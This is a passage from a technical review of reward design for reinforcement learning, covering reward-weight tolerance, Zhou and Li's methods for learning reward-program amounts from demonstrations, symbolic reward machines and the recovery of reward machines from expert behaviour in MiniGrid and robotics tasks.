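Part of the disagreement with Booth and colleagues comes from what each study measured. Selder and colleagues tested policies at the end of training, while Booth and colleagues counted every step of training, so slow learning lowered the scores. Larger bonuses slowed the arm's learning. Training took about 12 million steps to converge with a weight of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. All three fit within the 35 million steps allowed, but with a limit of 15 million the two larger bonuses would have looked worse. Selder and colleagues varied the weights but not the learning algorithm, so their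 results don't rule out overfitting to an algorithm.

The tasks also differ in whether the rewards compete. In the button task, the distance penalty brings the finger to the right button and the bonus makes the arm press it. A larger bonus makes pressing more attractive, which is what the designer wants. A bonus of 0.25 was too small, and the arm usually approached the button without pressing it. This is probably because a correct press brings up a new target, often farther away, so the bonus has to outweigh the extra distance penalty.

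In Hungry Thirsty, a reward for not being thirsty can compete with eating. Take the sparse reward and add b for being hungry but not thirsty. Repeating the earlier calculation, but including the trips on which the agent gets thirsty early and turns back, fetching food is better than staying at the water only if:

- food 3 moves away: b is less than about 0.71
- food 9 moves away: b is less than about 0.37

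Competing rewards caused failures in the arm study too. The effort penalty discourages all movement, and with weights above 10 the arm could not complete the button task under three of the four formulas for effort. How often the agent can earn a reward also matters. When the finger had to follow a moving target and earned the bonus at every step, a bonus weight of 8 gave worse results than weights of 1 or less. Selder and colleagues did not test penalties for failure, such as the crash penalties in driving, where the designer must decide how much risk to accept.

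Sub-goal rewards for software agents show a similar pattern. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps, with extra rewards for reaching milestones. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the success rate was 39.7% without milestone rewards and 44.0% with a milestone weight of 0.3. The rate stayed high at weights up to 0.75 and fell at 0.9, probably because the milestones began to overshadow the final goal. The choice of weight could have only a limited effect, since milestones added about four percentage points at best.

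Ratner and colleagues measure tolerance by an environment's feasible set, which is all the reward functions that produce the desired behaviour there. In Hungry Thirsty, every b below 0.37 works at both distances, while values between 0.37 and 0.71 work only when the food is close. In a further study with 80 people, participants who designed a separate reward for each environment spent less time on environments with larger feasible sets. But larger feasible sets also led to more regret in new environments. When many amounts produce the right behaviour, the designer can't learn much from that behaviour about which of them will work elsewhere.

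## Learning the amounts of a reward program from demonstrations

More than half of the designers in the Hungry Thirsty study chose amounts that rewarded something other than the intended behaviour in at least one layout, even though they knew what the agent was supposed to do. Zhou and Li's method, Programmatic Reward Design by Example, learns the amounts from demonstrations instead. An engineer writes a sketch and an expert demonstrates the task. An algorithm then uses the sketch, its symbolic constraint and the expert's trajectories, usually ten, to look for amounts that would explain what the expert did.

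The name comes from programming by example, where a user supplies some inputs with the desired outputs and the computer finds a program that fits. Here the outputs would be rewards, which the demonstrations don't include. A demonstration of the door-key task shows when the expert picks up the key, but not whether picking it up should earn 0.2 or 0.5. The algorithm therefore needs an assumption that connects rewards with behaviour.

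### Higher rewards make a trajectory exponentially more likely

The assumption is that an expert usually, but not always, chooses trajectories with high rewards. For a reward program l, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ | l) = p(τ) × exp(l(τ)) / Z

Here l(τ) is the trajectory's total undiscounted reward. The factor p(τ) accounts for what the environment determines, such as where the key lies, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. Inverse reinforcement learning based on this assumption is called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

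The formula describes an agent that maximises its expected return plus its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its behaviour is. Suppose there are two routes, with returns of 1 and 0:

- always taking the better route: 1 + 0 = 1
- choosing at random: 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19
- taking the better route 73% of the time: 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31

No other percentage does better than 73%, which is also what the formula gives, since e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. (Zhou and Li's paper misprints this objective as minimising the return minus the entropy. Zhou and Li give the standard version in their 2022 follow-up. It also agrees with *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), the tutorial they cite, where the agent's reward for each action is reduced by the logarithm of the action's probability.)

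Under this assumption, the absolute size of the rewards matters. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which route is better, but it changes how often the agent should take it:

| Difference in total reward | How often the agent takes the better route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) makes the scale explicit with a temperature that controls how strongly the formula favours high rewards. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10.

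This removes some of the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Setting every amount to zero no longer fits the demonstrations, because it predicts random behaviour. If an expert takes the better of two routes nine times out of ten, their rewards should differ by about 2.2. But if the expert takes it all ten times, we can only infer that the difference is large. A difference of 2.2 gives ten out of ten a probability of 35%, a difference of 5 gives it 94%, and larger differences always fit better.

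Other methods fix the scale in advance. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, start from the same formula to learn how much weight to give each feature of a robot's behaviour. After every update they rescale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, on the grounds that scaling doesn't change what a reward function means. This also made training more stable. Without the rescaling, the score on a four-legged running task fell from 8.49 to 3.23, although on a humanoid task it rose slightly.

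### What the totals leave open

The scale alone doesn't determine how to divide the reward among the sub-goals. In a good demonstration of the door-key task, the expert picks up the key once, unlocks the door once and reaches the goal once. The total reward is ?₄ + ?₂ + ?₁, so amounts of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 explain the demonstration as well as 0, 0 and 1.7.

The two assignments differ only in how they treat incomplete runs. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of run, apart from the effect of the rewards:

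| Run | Total with 0.2, 0.5 and 1 | Total with 0, 0 and 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| achieves nothing | 0 | 0 |
| gets the key only | 0.2 | 0 |
| gets the key and unlocks the door | 0.7 | 0 |
| completes the task | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Predicted share of complete runs | 56% | 65% |

The second assignment fits better because the expert always completes the task. Based on total rewards alone, a perfect expert is best explained by a sparse reward, which the sketch was meant to replace. Any preference for rewarding sub-goals has to come from the constraints or from a more detailed comparison of behaviour.

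### Comparing behaviour step by step

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) provides the more detailed comparison. A neural network called the discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they come from the expert. Training improves the discriminator while adjusting the agent's policy so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. If training succeeds, the agent behaves like the expert.

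A later variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, gives the discriminator a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where f is a reward computed by a neural network and π is the probability that the agent would choose this action. Suppose the expert, standing at the locked door with the key, unlocks it 80% of the time, and the agent does so 20% of the time. With f = ln 0.8, D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Once the agent also unlocks the door 80% of the time, D is 0.5 and the discriminator can only guess. In general, the best f is the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing the action.

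Zhou and Li replace π with exp(r), where r is the reward program's output for that step. They adjust the amounts in the program, instead of adjusting the policy directly, to make the discriminator fail. The discriminator fails completely when r equals f at every step.

This creates a difficulty, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. An exact match would require every reward to be zero or negative, while in the sketches a negative number means a penalty. Zhou and Li therefore have the algorithm learn one more number and subtract it from every step's reward when it compares the program with the demonstrations. Suppose the expert chooses ordinary moves with a probability of about 0.5 and unlocks the door with a probability of 0.9. If the extra number is 0.69, the matching rewards are:

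- an ordinary move: ln 0.5 + 0.69 = 0
- unlocking the door: ln 0.9 + 0.69 ≈ 0.59

In this example, unlocking earns a positive reward because the expert's choice is more predictable there than elsewhere. Predictable choices are often valuable for the task, but not always.

Zhou and Li train the agent itself without the subtraction because, they say, the number is constant. But subtracting a constant at every step affects the best policy when episodes differ in length. In the example, a 30-step run would lose about 21 and a 60-step run about 42, so the reward that explains the demonstrations strongly favors finishing quickly. The agent's own reward lacks this incentive, and only the discount factor of 0.99 encourages the agent to finish quickly.

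### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The agent attempts the task several times with its current policy.
2. A small neural network, the sampler, gives a mean and a variance for each hole. Together these define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the amounts.
3. The program with the mean amounts, which is the most likely program, assigns rewards to the agent's runs. A standard algorithm such as PPO uses these rewards to improve the policy.
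4. The algorithm draws 16 sets of amounts from the Gaussian and calculates what each would have paid for the same runs.
5. It updates the neural reward f so that the discriminator makes fewer mistakes.
6. It updates the sampler to favour amounts that lead the discriminator to make more mistakes.

The sampler's objective also includes the entropy of the Gaussian, which discourages the sampler from settling on one set of amounts too early. At the end, the algorithm returns the mean amounts and the trained policy.

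Running 16 programs on every trajectory would be slow because the sketches search through past steps, so Zhou and Li first evaluate the parts without holes, such as the number of times the agent has closed the door. They then only have to insert each set of amounts into the result.

The algorithm samples reward amounts because it can't rely on gradients, which neural networks follow to learn. A gradient describes how a small change in each number would change the result, but conditions in a reward program can make the result jump. In the door-key sketch, for instance, the penalty for closing the door disappears abruptly once it exceeds the cap, and the slope on either side does not reflect the jump.

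The sampler avoids the problem because the algorithm only needs the gradient of the Gaussian, which is smooth. If J(l) is the score of program l and q(l) is its probability under the sampler, then

gradient of the average score ≈ average of J(l) × (gradient of log q(l))

Take a single hole with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For the mean, the gradient of log q at a sampled amount h is (h − 0.3)/0.01. Suppose the algorithm draws 0.4, with a score of −1, and 0.2, with a score of −3:

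½ × [−1 × 10 + (−3) × (−10)] = 10

The result is positive, so the mean moves up, towards the better score. The program can contain any conditions, because the calculation uses only its scores. The updates are noisy, however, because each relies on only 16 samples.

**Reusing the agent's runs.** To score a set of amounts properly, the algorithm would need typical trajectories for those amounts, but training 16 agents in every round would be far too expensive. It uses importance sampling instead, which means giving more weight to those of the current agent's runs that the candidate program makes more likely. The weight of a run is

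exp(total reward) / (probability that the agent chose those actions)

divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose one run completes the task, with a total of 1.7, and another stops after unlocking the door, with a total of 0.7. If the agent was equally likely to produce either, their weights are 73% and 27%. If the incomplete run was four times as likely, the complete run gets 92% of the weight, to make up for its rarity.

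Reweighting can't help with events that never occur. If none of the agent's runs reaches the goal, no choice of weights will produce an example of reaching it. Long runs are also a problem, because their probabilities are products of many factors. If the agent chose its actions with a probability of 0.9 at each step in one run and 0.8 in another, the probabilities of the two runs differ by a factor of about 130,000 after 100 steps, so a single run can receive almost all the weight.

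Zhou and Li prove an error bound for a variant that uses two batches of runs, but the bound is of little practical use because it depends on the smallest probability that the agent gives to any possible trajectory. If each action has a probability of at least 0.01, that minimum can be as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰ for a run of 100 steps, and the bound would then need roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ runs to become useful.

**Penalizing broken constraints.** In theory, amounts that break the constraint should have a probability of zero. A Gaussian gives them some probability, however small, which would make the sampler's objective minus infinity. The algorithm therefore checks only the mean amounts. It writes each constraint in the form u ≤ 0, such as ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0, and adds a penalty that grows with u when u is positive. Zhou and Li multiply the penalty by 100 million, so even a violation of 0.1 adds about 5 million. This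 makes the constraint close to absolute for the mean, but the 16 sampled sets of amounts may still break it.

### Results on three tasks

All three tasks come from MiniGrid, and each is harder than the last. The first is the 8×8 door-key task. In the second, KeyCorridor, the agent searches several rooms for a key and then picks up a ball in a locked room. In the third, ObstructedMaze, boxes hide the keys and green balls block the locked doors. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so it often has to put things down and pick them up again. Zhou and Li measured performance by the sparse default reward, which is at most 1.

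With ten demonstrations per task, the method produced good policies with fewer steps of experience than algorithms trained on the default reward. These included AGAC, which has a built-in incentive to explore and had the best previous results on the two harder tasks. The imitation methods, GAIL and the related GAN-GCL, did much worse. Both stayed close to zero on the door-key task and failed on KeyCorridor. RIDE, which rewards an agent for changing its surroundings, also stayed close to zero on the door-key task.

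| Task | Fewer demonstrations | Larger version used to test the learned amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Door-key, 8×8 | 1 worked as well as 10 | 16×16 |
| KeyCorridor, 6×6 | 1 worked as well as 10 | 10×10 and 16×16 |
| ObstructedMaze, two rooms | 6 worked about as well as 10, but performance dropped sharply below 6 | up to nine rooms |

When new agents trained in the larger versions with the amounts that the algorithm had learned in the small ones, they again needed less experience than agents trained on the default reward. Such transfer is plausible because the programs refer to events, such as unlocking a door, rather than positions on a map. In the KeyCorridor sketch, however, the amounts determine how many doors the agent can earn a reward for opening, so Zhou and Li expect the program to transfer only if the number of doors doesn't change too much.

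A single demonstration is enough in the door-key task because the algorithm has only five numbers to learn, and one good run contains every useful event. A good expert doesn't drop the key or close the door, so the algorithm can learn the penalties for these actions only by contrasting the demonstration with the agent's own mistakes. The agent makes plenty of mistakes however few demonstrations there are. The constraints also help determine the amounts.

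### Random amounts that satisfy the constraints

To find out how much the learned amounts matter, Zhou and Li compared them with random ones. For each task they generated three sets of amounts by training the sampler only to satisfy the constraints, without any demonstrations. They then trained agents on the larger versions of the tasks:

| Task | Random amounts | Learned amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Door-key, 16×16 | faster than the default reward | fastest |
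| KeyCorridor, 10×10 | slower than the default reward | fastest |
| ObstructedMaze, up to nine rooms | competitive early on, then performance tended to fall | no such decline |

In the door-key task, an engineer who writes the sketch and the constraints can pick almost any permitted amounts and still gain something. In KeyCorridor, picking amounts this way is worse than not writing a reward program. Both sketches describe their tasks correctly and both sets of constraints are sensible, so the difference must come from the amounts.

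The decline in ObstructedMaze is the most worrying result for a designer, because a short trial would have missed it. Zhou and Li don't explain it. The agents may have gradually learned to collect rewards for intermediate events instead of getting the ball. If so, the total reward from the program would have kept rising while the default reward fell, which would be easy to check by plotting both.

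Three random sets per task is a small sample. If the learned amounts were no better than a random set, they would still have a 1 in 4 chance of coming out best in any one task, but only about a 1 in 64 chance of doing so in all three. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, though the size of the advantage is much less certain.

It is also unclear what "random" means here. Training on the constraints alone stops changing the sampler once its mean satisfies them, so the resulting amounts depend on where the network started and may lie just inside the permitted region. They may also differ in scale from the learned amounts. The constraints for the door-key task and KeyCorridor don't fix the scale, which can affect how well an algorithm learns. Rescaling the random amounts to match the learned ones in overall size would show whether the learned amounts have better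 ratios or just a more convenient scale.

None of these experiments includes amounts chosen by hand, so they don't show whether the algorithm beats an engineer's guess, which is the more practical question. The learned amounts also take more work than the random ones, since someone has to provide demonstrations and train an agent in the smaller environment first.

### Weaker constraints

Zhou and Li also ran the door-key task with no constraints, leaving the demonstrations to determine all five amounts. The agent matched the performance of one trained on the default reward after almost the same amount of experience. Both learned more slowly than an agent trained with the constraints. Zhou and Li regard this result as strong evidence for the algorithm because it found workable amounts from demonstrations alone.

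That is a fair reading, because unconstrained amounts could easily have led the agent to play with the key forever. But the sketch and ten demonstrations together gave no advantage over a reward given only for reaching the goal. Random amounts that satisfied the constraints did better than that reward, although in a larger grid and with the amounts fixed throughout training. In this task, much of the benefit seems to come from a few inequalities that an engineer could write in minutes.

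For KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li kept only the constraints on the signs of the rewards. For example, dropping an unused key still couldn't earn a positive reward, but the penalty no longer had to cancel the reward for picking it up. As in the door-key task, the agent could then gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, so the demonstrations have to rule this out. The agent still learned faster than with the default reward, but training was less stable than with the full constraints. In the later finite-state version of the method, removing all the constraints led to failure in both of the harder tasks.

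A wrong constraint can also do harm. The last door-key constraint is printed with what is probably the wrong sign. If the experiments used it as printed, the penalty for closing the door would almost never have applied, and the good results would show that this penalty isn't needed. The paper lists the sketches and constraints but not the learned amounts, which would settle whether this happened. It is odd to leave them out when the method's advantage is that people can read the result.

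### Other sketches for the same maze

The sketch for ObstructedMaze has just over 40 lines and a dozen holes. Unlike the door-key sketch, it revises earlier rewards. When the agent unlocks a door, the program sets the reward for every step since the previous unlocking to zero, then rewards only the steps that helped, such as opening the box that held the right key or moving the ball that blocked the door. If the agent opened boxes at steps 10, 20 and 30, found the key in the third and unlocked the door at step 50, the program would reward opening the third box but not the first two.

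Zhou and Li chose this design because it is hard to judge an action in the maze before it has led to anything useful. Until the agent unlocks a door, the program rewards exploring, up to a limit. Once the agent has seen the target ball, the reward depends only on picking up the ball and on picking up or dropping a key.

Zhou and Li wrote two alternative sketches. One leaves out the revision of past rewards. The other also counts opening and unlocking doors as exploration, and stops rewarding exploration once the rewards from doors reach the amount for finding the target, which limits the total reward for a run. They ran the algorithm with both sketches and plotted the learning curves, but drew no conclusion from them. The engineer still has to choose the events, limits and conditions for each version, and demonstrations don't help with any of these choices.

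### How much the sketch contributes

GAIL and GAN-GCL failed with the same demonstrations as the reward program, but they had no sketch and had to learn from raw observations that keys and doors matter. The reward program had this knowledge built in, along with a memory of past events and a function that recognises each event. The comparison therefore shows that a sketch, constraints and demonstrations together beat demonstrations alone, but not that this algorithm is a particularly good way to fill the holes. A fairer comparison would give a simpler method the same list of events and have it learn a weight for each.

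Two later studies come closer to isolating the value of structure. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model write code for the features and then learned the weights from five demonstrations. On the four-legged running task, inverse reinforcement learning scored 0.88 without these features and 5.05 with them, before the model had revised any of its code. On two tasks with robot hands, both scores stayed near zero until the model revised its features. Each score is the best of three runs.

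Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, also learned from five demonstrations per task, in simulated tasks such as pulling a lever. A language model writes a program that estimates progress, and Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure, fits the program's numbers. The fit is judged by whether the program identifies the right stage of the task, whether estimated progress rises over time, and how often the resulting bonus is non-negative. This doesn't require the exponential assumption or training an agent. The bonuses are potential-based, so badly fitted numbers can slow learning but can't change the best policy.

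When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same inputs and objective, the network tracked progress through successful runs slightly better (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.97 for the program). But it was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random runs, where its correlation with the simulator's reward was 0.60, against 0.80 for the program. With objects in new positions, the gap was smaller (0.52 for the network and 0.57 for the program). The network was trained only on successes and had little basis for judging failures, whereas a program can specify what counts as progress. This supports Zhou and Li's general approach, though not their particular algorithm.

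Imitation without a sketch can also work on these mazes. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) returned to a smaller door-key task, on a 6×6 grid, with neural rewards and ten demonstrations. They argue that the reward function that best fits the demonstrations may still be wrong for the task, especially when demonstrations are few. They instead consider every reward function that fits nearly as well as the best one, and train a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. If one policy loses nothing under one reward function but 10 under another, and a second policy loses 2 and 3, the method selects the second policy. Adding this method to GAIL produced good policies with less experience.

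The same argument applies to reward programs. Many sets of amounts fit ten good runs through a maze about equally well, and the 2021 algorithm trains its agent on only one of them, the mean of the Gaussian. The variance gives some idea of how uncertain each amount is, but the algorithm doesn't use it to train the agent.

This evidence about filling holes all comes from small grids in which a program can recognise every event. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that reward programs shift much of the difficulty to dividing up the task, designing features and getting reliable information about the environment. A robot with a camera may not be able to detect reliably whether it has unlocked a door, and if the program's variables leave out something important, changing the amounts can't make up for it. *GRACE* (2025) tries to reduce the engineer's work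 by having language models infer the whole program, including its structure, from demonstrations.

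## The key-corridor task: separating structure from amounts

Reward programs track past events by searching the trajectory, while reward machines use a finite set of stages. In 2022, Zhou and Li combined the two in what they call a symbolic reward machine. Their main example is KeyCorridor, in which an agent must find a key hidden in one room, unlock the door of another and pick up a ball there. The agent can carry only one object, so it has to drop the key before picking up the ball. Zhou and Li trained agents on this task with different reward structures and amounts.

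### What a symbolic machine adds

In a simple reward machine, an event triggers each transition and the transition has a fixed reward. A transition in a symbolic reward machine has four parts, (q, ψ, r, q′):

- q and q′ are the machine's states before and after the transition.
- ψ, the guard, is a condition on the whole trajectory so far.
- r is a formula that calculates the reward from the whole trajectory.

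If no guard holds, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is zero. Guards and reward formulas can both contain holes.

The KeyCorridor machine has three working states: before the agent finds the key, before it unlocks the door, and afterwards. The agent has to open other doors to find the key, so a designer may want to reward opening them. But Zhou and Li warn that a fixed reward for every door can lead the agent to search for doors to open, while a penalty would discourage exploration. Their machine instead treats the door rewards as an advance on the reward for finding the key. Let k be the reward for the key, d the reward for opening a door and c the penalty for closing one. The nth opening earns d only if

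n × (d + c) < k

When the agent finds the key, it receives k minus the door rewards it has already collected. With k = 1 and d = c = 0.1, only the first four door openings earn a reward. An agent that opens three doors gets 0.3 for the doors and 0.7 for the key, while one that opens ten gets 0.4 and 0.6, so both receive a total of 1.

The symbolic machine avoids the extra states that a plain machine would need to count the doors. But the agent can no longer see which stage it is in, as the coffee robot could with a plain machine. In Zhou and Li's definition, the combined state includes the entire trajectory, and the agent sees only its observations of the environment.

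A designer can also encode most of the task in the guards instead of the states. Zhou and Li found that listing the sub-tasks was far from adequate for ObstructedMaze, the hardest of their tasks, so their machine for it has only three states (the start, after the agent has seen the ball, and the end). Such a machine is fairly similar to their earlier reward programs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses the same name for a different purpose. The guards of its machines read the environment's ordinary observations, so the user doesn't have to write a labelling function.

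### Four rewards for one task

Zhou and Li first set the amounts by hand. Picking up the ball earned 1, unlocking the door 0.5, and opening a door or dropping the used key 0.1. Closing a door or picking up the used key cost 0.1, and finding the key earned nothing. They again measured performance by the sparse default reward:

| Structure | Amounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain machine | set by hand | no performance after 5 million steps |
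| Symbolic machine | the same | better |
| Symbolic machine | two changed: 0.1 for finding the key, 0 for dropping it after use | better still |
| Symbolic machine | learned from demonstrations | best |

(The paper's appendix numbers the holes differently from its main text, so the second change may instead concern dropping an unused key.)

The first two rows have the same amounts but different structures, so the improvement must come from the structure, which includes the guards. Because the guards contain amounts, the same numbers can lead to very different rewards. If the symbolic machine used the door test given in the appendix, then k was 0 and d + c was 0.2, and the agent could earn nothing for opening doors before it found the key. The plain machine gave 0.1 for each of those doors. The symbolic machine may therefore have done better mainly because it did not reward them. Setting that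 reward to zero in the plain machine would have tested this without any counting.

The second and third rows are better evidence about amounts because they share the same structure and differ in only two of the eight amounts. Raising k to 0.1 still isn't enough to activate the door rewards, so the improvement probably comes from rewarding the agent for finding the key.

The last row is less clear evidence about learning amounts from demonstrations. Zhou and Li's constraints for this task require d + c ≤ k, which both sets of hand-picked amounts break. The revised set also rewards picking up the key without penalizing the agent for dropping it unused, which another constraint forbids. So the learned amounts beat two quick guesses, and an engineer who had followed the constraints might have done better. The comparison also didn't include a plain machine with learned amounts, so it can't show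 whether better amounts would have made the plain structure work.

A further experiment partly answers the point about constraints. As in 2021, Zhou and Li trained agents in a larger version of KeyCorridor with three random sets of amounts that satisfied every constraint. All of these agents failed, while agents with the learned amounts did well. Since the structure and the constraints were the same, the amounts made the difference. This result is stronger than the earlier one, where random amounts only slowed learning. However, the appendix reports that agents with the learned amounts needed about as many steps as agents with the default sparse reward, whereas the main text reports significantly fewer for the larger versions. It is therefore uncertain whether writing the program and learning its amounts improved on a sparse reward here.

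Structure can be as hard to choose as reward amounts. For ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li compared three machines, one of which revised earlier rewards after the agent unlocked a door. That machine did best in a maze with two rooms and worst in a maze with nine. They suggest that the revisions left too few rewards to learn from in the larger maze. A designer who tested the machines only in the small maze would have chosen the one that did worst in the large maze.

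### A random reward between the machine and the discriminator

The 2021 algorithm put the program's rewards directly into the discriminator. The 2022 method adds a step between them:

1. The sampler draws a set of amounts.
2. The machine uses these amounts to calculate a reward for each step of a trajectory.
3. A random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 is added to every reward in the trajectory.
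4. The discriminator uses the noisy rewards to judge whether the trajectory came from the expert.

Zhou and Li call the method hierarchical because of these levels. It is Bayesian because it starts by treating all amounts that satisfy the constraints as equally likely, then searches for the most probable amounts given which trajectories came from the expert.

In practice, the discriminator gets its rewards from a neural network, f, with the same kind of noise, and the algorithm penalizes differences between f and the machine. Because both have noise of the same size, the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between their rewards, and for a single step it is half the square. If f gives 0.6 for unlocking a door, an amount of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.005, and an amount of 0.1 has one of 0.125.

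This makes sampling much simpler, because the sampler only has to find amounts that bring the machine's rewards close to those of f on the trajectories already collected. Unlike the earlier algorithm, it doesn't need to reweight runs.

The new method again learned good policies in fewer steps than standard algorithms trained on the default reward. A single demonstration was enough in all three tasks, whereas the 2021 algorithm needed about six for ObstructedMaze. When Zhou and Li kept only the constraints on the signs of the amounts, the agents reached similar performance in the two harder tasks, and reached it faster in KeyCorridor. Zhou and Li conclude that the full constraints had ruled out some good amounts. They did not compare the two algorithms directly, so it is hard to tell how much the random reward contributed.

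### Different amounts, identical experts

Zhou and Li call a set of amounts correct if it satisfies the constraints and gives the expert at least as high an average return as any other policy. Setting every amount to zero meets this definition. Assuming a noisy expert, who usually but not always chooses the better action, rules out that solution but leaves many others.

Take a task with only a key and a door. Without the key, the agent can pick it up or wait. With the key, it can unlock the door, which ends the run, or drop the key. Every step costs 1, there is no discounting, and there are two possible sets of amounts:

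| | Pick up key | Drop key | Unlock door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In any run that ends with unlocking the door, the agent picks up the key once more than it drops it. The rewards for these events therefore add up to 1 under both A and B, however often the agent drops the key. A noisy expert also behaves identically under the two sets: at each opportunity, it picks up the key 63% of the time and unlocks the door 79% of the time. No number of demonstrations, even with mistakes included, could show which set the expert had.

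But A and B differ for an agent that is still learning. Under B it gets 0.5 as soon as it finds the key, while under A it gets nothing until it opens the door. Designers reward sub-goals to provide this kind of earlier reward, but an expert who has finished learning behaves the same way under A and B.

A learning algorithm will still return one set of amounts. In Zhou and Li's method, the ideal f is again the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Here that is −0.46 for picking up the key, −1 for waiting, −0.24 for unlocking the door and −1.54 for dropping the key. With an offset of 1, so that waiting earns zero, the amounts become:

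- picking up the key: 0.54
- dropping it: −0.54
- unlocking the door: 0.76

With the same cost per step, this third set produces the same behaviour. It rewards finding the key, even if the expert's real reward was A. This reward may well help a new agent learn, but it comes from how the algorithm chooses between equally good explanations.

Other situations could distinguish A from B. Suppose the expert has one step left in the run and doesn't have the key. Under A, picking up the key is pointless, so the expert does it 50% of the time. Under B, it earns 0.5, so the expert does it 62% of the time. A collection of successful demonstrations wouldn't include this situation.

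The same ambiguity affects every reward machine, because potential-based bonuses don't change how a noisy expert behaves either. For example, the reward machine for the coffee task and its shaped version would produce identical demonstrations, even though the shaped version rewards breaking a decoration.

### Recovering the machine itself

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, ask what can be learned from behaviour when the structure is unknown too. They assume the learner knows how the environment works, which event each location represents, and how likely a noisy expert is to choose each action after every possible history of events up to some length. The learner sees neither the rewards nor the machine's state.

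The method finds places where the expert acts differently depending on what has already happened. A robot standing between the coffee station and the office will usually go one way if it has coffee and the other way if it doesn't. The machine must therefore be in different states after those two histories. The method collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a solver for logical constraints, which tries machines with one state, then two, and so on, until it finds one where the two histories in every pair lead to different states. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then finds the reward amounts.

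Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if the best noisy policy for each chooses actions with the same probabilities after every history. They prove that their method recovers the true machine up to this equivalence if it can observe histories of length

(number of environment states) × (maximum number of machine states)²

This is enough because any disagreement between the true machine and the recovered one that shows up after a long history also shows up after a shorter one. The formula gives the number of possible combinations of the environment's state and the two machines' states when the machines run side by side. A history longer than this must repeat a combination, and removing the steps between the two occurrences leads to the same final combination.

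In one example, an agent patrols four rooms in order on a grid with 16 squares. The machine has four states, so the formula gives a history length of 256, but a length of 6 was enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which were identical except for the names of their states. When a hallway separated the rooms, the method used histories of length 9.

Policy equivalence can make an expert's behaviour after success indistinguishable from its behaviour after failure. In another example, a robot must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a forbidden one. It earns 1 at every step forever if it succeeds, but if it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing. In both cases nothing it does afterwards affects its reward, so the noisy expert moves at random. When the solver could use up to four states, the number in the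 true machine, it found more than 1,000 machines that fit. With a limit of three states it found only one, apart from renaming, but this machine was smaller than the true one, probably because it merged success with failure.

### How many demonstrations this takes

These results assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the method to recorded demonstrations and applies it to a robotic arm and to data from experiments with mice. With a limited number of demonstrations, the method has to distinguish real differences in behaviour from those due to chance.

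For a task in which a robot must build three arrangements of blocks in order, Shehab and colleagues simulated runs of 20 steps each:

| Demonstrations | Machines that fit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 12 |
| 5,000 to 100,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 |

The four machines that remained after 5,000 runs were the true machine and one alternative, each under two sets of names. The last two were the true machine under both sets of names. The alternative differed in a single transition, which determined whether the robot lost some progress by returning to the first arrangement after building the second. An engineer could settle that question quickly, but the method needed many more demonstrations because the situation leads to only small differences in behaviour. When the robot also had to avoid a forbidden arrangement, even a million runs left some ambiguity.

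Zhou and Li wrote the structure by hand and accepted any reward amounts that trained a good agent, so they needed far fewer demonstrations than Shehab and colleagues, who were trying to rule out every machine that would behave differently.

The expert's mistakes also matter, because a noisy expert eventually tries everything, including dead ends, while a very good one keeps to a few efficient routes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes this problem for agents that learn a machine while they use it. Their runs cluster around near-optimal paths and lack the failures and alternative routes needed to work out the machine's other states. The paper proposes generating additional example runs from the machine learned so far.

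*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes another assumption, that the learner knows which locations count as events. The solver must infer the events and the machine together, but the formula for a sufficient length stays the same. In the patrol example, histories of up to nine steps gave about 414 million pairs to keep apart, which took almost 25 GB of memory.

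The method can reduce this by querying the expert on how it would act after particular histories. It chooses pairs of histories on which the remaining candidate machines are as evenly split as possible, so that each answer can eliminate about half of them. This reduced the memory for the pairs to 0.15 GB and halved the running time. In nearly 97% of trials, only the true machine was left, apart from renaming. The queries need answers, which are easy to get from a simulated expert but harder to get from a person who has supplied a fixed set of recordings. The 2026 method recovers only the events and the transitions between states, and leaves the reward amounts to a separate step.

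## Recovering a whole reward program from demonstrations with a language model

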